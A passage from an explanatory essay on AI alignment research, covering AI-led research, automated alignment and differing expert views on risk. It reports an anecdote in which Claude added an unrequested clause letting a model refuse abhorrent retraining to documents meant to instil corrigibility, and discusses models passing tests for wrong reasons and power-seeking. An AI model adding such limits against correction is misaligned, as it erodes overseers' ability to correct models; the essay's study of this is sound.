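AI systems also change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. By the time Kutasov and colleagues published their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had released several newer generations, and it has released more since. An alignment researcher who returns to a model after seven months might find it already obsolete, whereas a security economist could return to the same cybercrimes after seven years and make a useful comparison.

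The greatest difference is that AI now does part of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, which covers all the company's AI research, not just alignment. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents chose the methods and ran the experiments.

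This could let alignment research keep pace with the systems it studies, but it also means relying on a model to help correct models like itself. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice its errors. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a small example. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause saying that a model may decline to make a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, so the experiment failed. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may have been an innocent mistake. But Lundqvist found it only after asking why the experiment had failed, and a similar error in a successful experiment might have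 gone unnoticed.

### Whether it will be enough

Leike, one of the more optimistic researchers, argued in a January 2026 essay that alignment was still unsolved but increasingly looked solvable, partly because measured misbehaviour had fallen in newer models. In his view, people need to align an automated researcher well enough to trust it with the next stage of the work, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

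In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes how such an approach might succeed. Developers would start with situations in which an AI could not do serious harm even if it wanted to, and make sure that it follows instructions there and isn't merely pretending. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another until they could justifiably trust it where harm is possible, and give it instructions that rule out harmful behaviour. This is a plan rather than a forecast, and it depends on knowing when training generalises, which Lindsey's team does not yet know.

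Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that future ones still worried him greatly. People can still check most of what current models do, so they have had little practice supervising systems that outperform them, which is the hardest part of the problem. A model can also behave well in every test for the wrong reasons. And training agents to pursue long-term goals in the real world may favour those that seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

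MIRI's leaders are even more pessimistic and want governments to halt frontier development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good work by one company would be enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

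Leike and Hubinger work for the same company and broadly agree that current models behave fairly well. They disagree on how much that shows about systems whose work people can't check. Experiments like the one with weak teachers and strong students can provide some evidence in advance, because researchers know the right answers even though the teacher doesn't. But these experiments can't reproduce a student that understands its teacher's weaknesses and has a reason to exploit them.
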